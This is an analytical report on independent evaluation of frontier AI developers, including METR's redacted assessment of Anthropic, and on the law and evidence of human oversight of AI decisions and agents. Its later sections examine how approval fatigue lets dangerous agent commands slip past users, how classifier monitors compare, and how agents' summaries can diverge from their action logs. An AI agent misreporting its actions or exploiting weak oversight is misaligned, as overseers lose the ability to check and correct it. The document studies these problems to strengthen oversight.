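Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR had a great deal of what Casper calls outside-the-box access, which suited a study of how fast a company was progressing but would not have been enough to establish whether the unreleased models were safe.

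METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Under the terms it sets out, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

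The right to disclose redactions protected METR from having to present its weaker, public evidence as the full basis for its estimate. But outsiders cannot tell whether another evaluator would have interpreted the redacted evidence in the same way, and METR's own team did not fully agree.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with this number, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3.

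In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not establish that the review led to the decision.

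Before the assessment came out, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not play this role. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The tokens METR receives are worth money even if it only uses them for research. METR has about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. Above all, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

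METR's two critical reviews are evidence that it doesn't simply tell Anthropic what the company wants to hear, but they don't show what METR would have asked for or written if it hadn't needed Anthropic's consent. Of the four changes made in Gujarat, METR's arrangement includes only a partial version of one, since donors rather than Anthropic pay its staff. Anthropic chose the evaluator, nobody repeated the analysis of the hidden evidence, and METR's only reward for accuracy is its reputation, which is hard for outsiders to assess without seeing the same evidence.

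### Security, trade secrets and who may read what

Developers give two main reasons for limiting access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

The security concern is reasonable because an evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

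However, auditors can examine confidential material without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can let auditors run tests on a model's internals through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, as financial auditors often do. Anthropic followed the same principle when it provided METR with its own equipment and workspace. The remaining risk is that an auditor will leak what they have seen, a risk the company already takes with its thousands of employees.

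Trade secrets are a better reason for limiting what an auditor publishes than for limiting what she sees. Anthropic described its redactions as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Some of this secrecy serves the public, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was studying. But the company decides what to redact, so it could also remove facts that are merely embarrassing.

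Someone other than the company could make that decision. A regulator could read the full report and rule on disputed redactions, or a second evaluator could study the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusions. The second option would work like the repeat readings in Gujarat, without revealing secrets to competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions if there would have been no report without them, but suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

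### An audit that the developer cannot refuse

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, so they will no longer be able to avoid an audit by not inviting auditors in. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law with such a requirement.

Gujarat had required factories to have a yearly audit for more than a decade before the experiment, but the requirement alone did not produce honest reports. The honesty of AI audits will depend a lot on who picks the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone repeats part of their work. If each developer hires its own auditor, the few firms able to do the job will compete for a handful of very large clients, and losing one could cost a firm much of its income. The state could reduce the pressure to please clients by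 collecting a fee from every developer, assigning the auditors itself and paying a second team to re-examine a sample of the evidence.

A year is also a long time between audits of such companies. By METR's estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before it. Staff can use a new model for months before the company releases it, if it releases it at all. An annual audit might therefore come after a model has already helped build its successor, unless the developer must also call in the auditor whenever it gives staff a much more capable model.

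## How far does the law secure these conditions?

From 2028 Illinois will require audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI, but organisations that only use AI make many of the decisions about people. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with these organisations by regulating their human reviewers. A reviewer needs information, competence and authority, and the people who depend on her need evidence that her oversight works. Laws in the EU, Britain and California cover the reviewer's needs to different degrees, but hardly address the need for evidence.

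The EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign people to oversee it. Data protection law gives people extra rights when an important decision about them is made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation can therefore avoid some duties by showing that its reviewers were meaningfully involved.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, lending and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the benefits office were in the EU, its screening system would belong to the first group.

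Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, foreseeable risks, expected accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and help deployers interpret the output. This covers much of what a provider can supply, but the provider of the benefits office's system could still report 98.6% accuracy and leave reviewers unaware that 60% of flags are wrong. Only the office can measure that share. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, but it does not expressly require them to measure the share of wrong flags or tell reviewers what it is.

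The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For each one, the right-hand column below gives an obstacle that could remain at the benefits office.

| What the provider must enable | What could still get in the way |
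|---|---|
| Understanding the system's capacities and limits, and monitoring it for faults | The office has never measured how many flags are wrong |
| Staying aware of automation bias | Reviewers have seven minutes per claim |
| Interpreting the output correctly | The file has no payslip to compare with the flag |
| Deciding not to use the output, or overriding or reversing it | The head of claims changes the decision back |
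| Intervening in the system or stopping it | Only a manager who needs the savings can approve a stop |

The deployer controls all five of these obstacles, so the provider can't remove them. Article 26(2) therefore requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define these terms. At UnitedHealth, managers reportedly told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of a tool's forecast. A court might decide that an employee with such a target lacked authority, or that she had it because the software let her enter a different number. The Act has no express rule on targets, pay or conflicting duties, although these can undermine an overseer's intentions as well as her power.

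Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The benefits office could set its own caseload, reporting lines and rules about written reasons, as long as its overseers had the necessary support.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. As with the benefits office's reviewers, the second person is likely to catch fewer mistakes after seeing the first person's answer. "Separately" suggests that neither should know the other's answer, though the article does not explicitly require this.

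The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so this exception can remove the second check where a mistake would do great harm.

Article 27 comes closest to requiring evidence about the oversight. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private deployers must assess its effect on fundamental rights. They must describe how they will carry out human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong, and notify a supervisory authority of the results. The benefits office could truthfully write that four trained reviewers can override any flag and have 36 minutes for each claim, whether those reviewers corrected 84 of the 120 wrong flags each week or only ten.

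Even the provider's duties may shrink for some AI in products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new provision that lets the Commission limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, where product safety law already gives equal or better protection. These limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are affected.

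### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

Article 14 of the AI Act is apparently the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises it for expressly placing the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias on the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and accountability, which also affect the bias.

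They think courts could close part of this gap by reading Articles 14 and 26(2) together. If lawmakers considered automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, the "training" and "support" that deployers owe their overseers under Article 26(2) should cover it too. This reading is plausible, but a deployer could reply that lawmakers left the bias out of Article 26(2) after naming it in Article 14.

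A second criticism concerns the awareness requirement. A provider might think that a paragraph about automation bias in the manual is enough to meet it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it is not, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the measures have to work. Warnings alone may do little, since one did not stop the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment from discriminating. A smaller caseload might help a reviewer more than a warning, even if it did not make her more aware of her own bias.

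The duty would also be hard to enforce. If a reviewer at the benefits office wrongly upholds a flag, she may have trusted the system too much, misread a payslip or made a mistake she would have made without any system. An investigator could not tell which from one decision, and would need many, and preferably an experiment that varied what reviewers saw. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and the times logged for each decision.

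Even with many decisions, people may disagree about which ones were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example where a provider treats a hiring tool as unfair if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer may still judge the process fair, since one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's threshold does not decide whether the process is fair, because the overseer has to protect people's legal rights, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on a fixed ratio.

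Automation bias can also keep a system outside these rules altogether. A provider may classify a system in one of the listed fields as not high-risk if, for example, the system only checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. The provider makes this judgement itself before selling the system. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to a system that is only meant to support them. However, a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so the benefits office's provider could hardly use this exception for a system that scores claimants.

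Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist that psychologists have verified. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the best measure, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Under the Act, if the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission must also write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. A standard could specify how to test whether a screen encourages overreliance, but a provider's test would not show how reviewers behave under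 a particular employer's targets.

### When does human review count under the GDPR?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

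In their guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The Dutch authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes their warning against "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Organisations should also use their data protection impact assessments to record the degree of human involvement.

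In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a challenge by several drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. Only Uber had evidence about its reviewers, so it had to produce that evidence. The court found that Uber had not shown their intervention to be much more than symbolic. It therefore treated the removals as automated decisions and held that the drivers had a right to information about the reasoning behind them.

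The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that the Dutch authority treated the blocks as automated decisions because no human intervened at all.

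Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, it told Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals and that its policies include human review. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the maximum of 4%.

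The fine shows that regulators will punish a company severely if they find that nobody reviewed its decisions. The 2023 ruling is more informative about what a reviewer has to do, because Uber at least claimed to have reviewers in those cases. But neither the court nor the regulator measured how many of the system's mistakes a reviewer would catch. A company could respond to the fine and the ruling by giving reviewers more authority and better records, and still not know whether the reviewers corrected any mistakes.

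A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if the reviewer has real authority. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could meet all the AI Act's oversight requirements and still breach Article 22. If reviewers at the benefits office upheld 190 of 200 flags, a claimant could argue that the flag was the real decision. The office would then need evidence of how its reviewers reached their decisions.

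In July 2025 the Dutch authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention, organised around people, technology, process and governance. An organisation that follows it has to consider the reviewers' knowledge and authority, how the software presents its output, when and under what pressure people review it, and who is responsible for making the arrangement work. This scope fits the evidence on oversight better than a rule about individual reviewers would, because the timing of an output or a shortage of staff can stop even a capable reviewer from judging well. The guidance is not legally binding, but the same authority investigates breaches of Article 22.

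According to PPC Land, a Commission proposal of November 2025 would turn the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also make clear that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the amendment to the AI Act.

### Britain's move from prohibition to safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation can now automate most important decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.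 Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, distinguishes two roles for human review in this system. Review before a decision determines whether the decision counts as solely automated, while other review is a step that data protection law requires. The difference affects how many claimants wrongly lose their payments. If the benefits office had no reviewers and followed the system, 120 people with valid claims would lose their payments each week. If one in six contested the decision and won, 100 would still be without money. With the present reviewers, 36 people lose their payments and six win on appeal, which leaves 30. A right to ask for human review after the decision is therefore a poor substitute for review that everyone gets.

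Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can also make regulations specifying when involvement counts as meaningful. The government could use this power to add a requirement for evidence, but also to accept a weak form of review.

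For now, organisations depend mainly on the ICO, which began consulting on new guidance on 31 March 2026. It has already addressed a common problem in recruitment, explaining in *Meaningful human involvement* that reviewers must consider every candidate, not just those with the highest scores, and that helping to design the scoring model is not enough. If an employer receives 1,000 applications and its managers carefully read only the 50 that a tool ranks highest, the tool has still rejected the other 950 applicants by itself.

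Many employers do not seem to realise when their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its conclusion that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. The sample is too small to estimate how many do so nationally, but the finding suggests that organisations are poor judges of whether their own human involvement is meaningful.

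The ICO's audit toolkit goes further than the law. *Human review* recommends manageable caseloads, enough time, proper training, and independent reviewers who can influence senior decisions. It also recommends that organisations report test results to senior management and log overrides with the reasons for them. These recommendations cover all four needs. The log would be more useful if it also included reasons for accepting outputs.

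Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that a person's mere presence "in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement, and called for stronger legislation and tighter rules on automated decisions (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). According to Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output (*Human rights in the loop*, 2026). Crick adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Together these requirements come close to the definition of independent judgement, though an organisation would still have to check whether its reviewers met them.

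In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee also criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. It recommends a new AI law and a single regulator. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that high-risk systems would need approval before anyone supplied or used them, and that everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out checks suited to their role. Prior approval could allow a regulator to demand evidence that the oversight works before an agency relies on it, as Ben Green proposed.

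These are only recommendations. The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026. On 17 November, campaigners and researchers complained in a letter that it had not appeared. Open Rights Group published the letter on 1 December as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulator has written a more exact definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. By 1 January 2027, businesses that already use it for these decisions must tell people about it, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

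A business avoids these duties if a human is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The definition therefore covers competence, information and authority, and depends partly on what the reviewer does. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer can argue that a score is just one factor among several. In California, the employer would also have to show that someone analysed the score and the other relevant information. A recruiter who approved each rejection in five seconds without opening the CV would not meet the definition, and the software's logs could prove it.

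However, the test has no minimum time and no measure of success. A recruiter who read every CV but always deferred to the score might satisfy it, because she analysed the material and had the authority to decide otherwise. The rules also apply to businesses rather than public bodies, so they would not cover a Californian benefits office.

### Appointing overseers and testing them

The table compares what each law requires for human review. The entries for the GDPR include the authorities' guidelines.

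| Law | Information | Competence | Authority | Evidence that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Instructions and expected accuracy from the provider | Competence and training | Ability to override, and authority from the deployer | Some deployers must describe their oversight |
| GDPR | All relevant data | Competence to change the decision | Authority to change it | The organisation must be able to show that it complies |
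| UK GDPR as amended | Left to guidance or regulations | Left to guidance or regulations | Left to guidance or regulations | The organisation must be able to show that it complies |
| California's rules | The output and other relevant information | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | Authority to make or change the decision | None in the definition |

None of these laws expressly requires a deployer to find out how many of a system's mistakes its reviewers catch. The duty is arguably implicit, because the AI Act requires oversight to be effective and the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. But a court might accept training records, job descriptions and an override log as proof, even though these could be identical whether reviewers corrected 70% of wrong flags or 8%.

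Both groups might have the competence and authority that the law requires. The EDPS's definition would distinguish between them, because it describes meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. To find out how much each group improves decisions, someone has to check the decisions against the right answers.

There is a good case for leaving deployers discretion over how they organise review, because the evidence rarely supports one procedure for every workplace. Having people judge a case before they see the output seems to reduce deference, but it made no overall difference to accuracy in the heart-sound trial. Requiring it everywhere by law could slow work without preventing mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that fixed measures can overlook context, and that efforts to prevent automation bias may lead people to reject good advice. The resulting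 mistakes can harm the people the decisions are about.

Lawmakers could let an office choose its own caseload, screen design and reporting lines, but require it to measure the results and give them to a regulator. US bank regulators moved in this direction with SR 26-2, non-binding guidance which bases the assessment of a review on its rigour rather than on the organisation chart. At the benefits office, 50 seeded claims over three months would take reviewers 30 of their 1,560 hours, or about 2%. Preparing the claims and re-examining real decisions would take more time, but the office would learn whether the rest of the reviewers' hours were well spent.

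A testing duty could fail in several ways. An office might plant easy errors to get a good score, so someone independent would have to choose them. A small deployer with three flagged cases a month could not get a reliable result alone and would need to share tests with others. Managers might also avoid looking for mistakes that claimants could use in court, unless the law gave some credit to organisations that found and corrected their own.

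The duty to test reviewers could discourage human review. Organisations in Britain can now automate most decisions if they provide safeguards, so an office might find it cheaper to dismiss its reviewers than to test them. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the duty to the whole decision procedure, whether or not it includes a person. An office that removed its reviewers would then have to report that the number of people wrongly losing payments had risen from 36 a week to 120.

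## Can human judgement keep up with more capable systems and AI agents?

The benefits office needs its reviewers largely because most of the system's flags are wrong. With a much more accurate system, the reviewers might do more harm than good. AI agents can also ask for approval too often for anyone to consider each request carefully, and people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it.

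### When the system is better than its reviewer

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. The main test used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test works. The physician or the AI starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the case file reveals a finding only if the physician or the AI asks for it.

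According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The physicians worked alone, although a generalist would normally consult specialists about such a puzzling patient. The gap was still large in the emergency cases, which are closer to everyday work. But no physician in the study checked the AI's diagnoses, so the results do not directly show what would happen if physicians could override it.

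Some arithmetic helps here. Let a be the share of outputs that a system gets right, c the probability that a reviewer corrects a wrong output, and s the probability that she spoils a right one. After her review, the share of correct decisions is

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Review therefore improves accuracy only if c / s is greater than a / (1 − a).

| Share of outputs that are right | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to correct a wrong output than to spoil a right one |
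|---|---|
| 40% (the benefits office's flags) | 0.7 |
| 83% (the AI on the hard medical cases) | 4.9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

At the benefits office, even a mediocre reviewer improves on the flags. But on the hard medical cases, a physician who replaced the AI's diagnosis whenever she disagreed would lower accuracy to her own 36%. If her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, she would correct an AI error in about 6% of cases and replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in about 53%.

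Experiments with older systems support the same conclusion. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do best where people were better than the AI, while adding a person tended to lower performance where the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the average is weak evidence about current systems, but the pattern probably matters more now that AI is better than people at more tasks. *Human oversight of AI*, a psychology article in In-Mind, concludes that human involvement tends to reduce the accuracy of AI-based decisions.

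### Why keep a weaker reviewer?

A reviewer may recognise some of a system's mistakes even if the system is right more often than she is. She is most likely to do so when she has evidence the system lacked, as Allegheny County's call workers did.

She can also do well if the system indicates which outputs are doubtful. Suppose the benefits office buys a better system, which still flags 200 claims a week but gets only ten flags wrong. The reviewers correct seven of those ten but mistakenly override 10% of the 190 correct flags, so the number of mistakes rises from ten to 22. Suppose instead that all ten wrong flags are among the 20 with the lowest confidence scores, and that the reviewers examine only those 20. They correct seven flags and wrongly override one, which leaves four mistakes. Real scores seldom separate mistakes so neatly, but the example shows that reviewers who add mistakes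 when they check every flag can reduce them when they check only the doubtful ones.

There is little reason to have a person review a system that performs better than she does if she has only the information the system had and no sign of where it is unsure. Even then, the system may later become worse than she is. In the heart-sound trial, the physicians were less accurate than the AI at first but more accurate once it began to fail. An organisation that ends human review because a system has tested well needs another way to notice if the system gets worse.

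EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients would interact with MAI-DxO and physicians would assess them independently. The study should help show whether the AI's lead holds with real patients. However, comparing the two assessments will not show how well physicians correct the system, because that would require some physicians to see its diagnosis and decide whether to accept it.

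Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. In the example with 22 mistakes, review saves seven people from wrongly losing a payment, but the office also pays 19 invalid claims as a result. The office might accept this if it considers a wrongful refusal at least 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful payment. It should make that choice openly, because a report on accuracy alone would show only that the reviewers had reduced it.

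Oversight can make decisions fairer if a reviewer notices something relevant that the system ignores. Her own prejudices can also make them less fair, so the office has to compare results between groups before it can claim that oversight has made decisions fairer.

Accountability and the right to a hearing depend on what the reviewer can do. In-Mind gives the example of a doctor who approves an AI tool's diagnoses but cannot explain or change them. Patients may trust the diagnoses more because a doctor is involved, even though she has not improved them. A hearing requires someone who listens, gives reasons and can change the result, but that person does not have to check every output. The right to a hearing is therefore a stronger argument for careful review of contested decisions than for a quick look at all decisions.

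### Agents that ask for permission

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses which tools to use. At the benefits office, an agent might request tax records, write to employers, update files and stop payments. Its overseer has to judge a chain of actions instead of a single output. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow because agents act quickly and across many systems.

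One common safeguard is to require an agent to get approval before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

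Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate, like a low override rate, does not prove that people are careless. A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. The software blog Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline during a session.

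Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests by reflex. This is plausible, but users may also reject plans because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single request does, or just to ask for a different approach.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current ways of building and using agents make people worse at overseeing them. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging each of the agent's steps, foreseeing its consequences and following a plan that may change as the agent works. The agent also produces more text than she can read, so she falls back on shortcuts. The paper cites research on experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to reflect what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests.

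Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour these summaries, and the next version of the agent will be harder to check.

Mitchell and colleagues question the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that no screen design can fix a bad workload or target. They also doubt that training will make agents safe enough to need no oversight, partly because training often depends on the approval of the same tired users.

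Their paper sets out a position and reports no new experiment. Anthropic's test supports the claim that attention falls within a session, but not the stronger claim that overseers lose their abilities over time, which needs evidence from months or years of work.

### Fewer requests and better information

The simplest remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what an agent may do alone, having people review completed work in batches, and having software do any check that needs no judgement. Suppose an agent handles the benefits office's 200 flagged claims a week and asks for 12 approvals on each. The four reviewers would get 2,400 requests a week and have three minutes for each. With two requests per claim, they would have 18 minutes for each.

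This remedy has the most supporting evidence. In Anthropic's "auto mode", the classifier checks actions in place of most requests to the user. Anthropic made this mode the default on several plans in August 2026, though enterprise customers still have to choose it. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

However, Anthropic tested its own product, and the company benefits when customers let agents run for longer. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at companies that adopted the feature submit about 25% more code changes. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Its catch rate doesn't measure how often it blocks safe commands, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

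A classifier may share some of the agent's blind spots. Ghanem cites research that found AI models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. An organisation that relies on one model to check another should therefore test the checker on mistakes the agent has made, as well as on planted ones.

Some actions are serious enough that a person should approve them every time. To identify them, an organisation could adapt the five criteria that Ghanem proposes for software security: how much harm an action could do, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly it has to happen, how easily someone can check it, and whether an attacker might interfere. The benefits office could let its agent request a tax record without approval, but require a person to approve stopping a payment, demanding money back or sending a file to fraud investigators. If an action has to happen within seconds,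 a person cannot approve it in time, so someone has to set limits beforehand and check the result afterwards.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who works in roughly this way. He lets the agent run without asking for approval on his own code, but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams. His example shows that the division is practical for one person, but not that it prevents more mistakes. Ghanem's framework is also still a proposal.

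The person who approves an action also needs information that the agent did not write, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. The office's screen could show the payslip from the original file and the amount at stake from the payment system. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of their actions, since the two sometimes differ. Few people could read every log, so auditors would have to check a sample or use software to find discrepancies.

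This remedy has the least direct evidence. Allegheny County's call workers probably benefited from having records that their tool's fault had not affected, but they judged one score at a time. An organisation could test the remedy by planting the same errors in two groups of requests and including the original records with only one group.

### Losing the skill to check

Tiredness passes with rest, but skills people stop using may be harder to recover. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operators get less practice, but they still have to take over in the rare cases it cannot handle.

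The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, which had introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without AI, and the researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI.

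| Examinations without AI | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After they introduced it | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

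The study was observational, so other explanations are possible. The two groups contained different patients, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have grown used to the marks on the screen and searched less carefully without them, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

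The study also did not measure whether doctors who use the AI still find the growths it misses, which is the most important question for oversight. Its findings are a good reason to watch for skill loss, but they do not prove that AI generally causes it.

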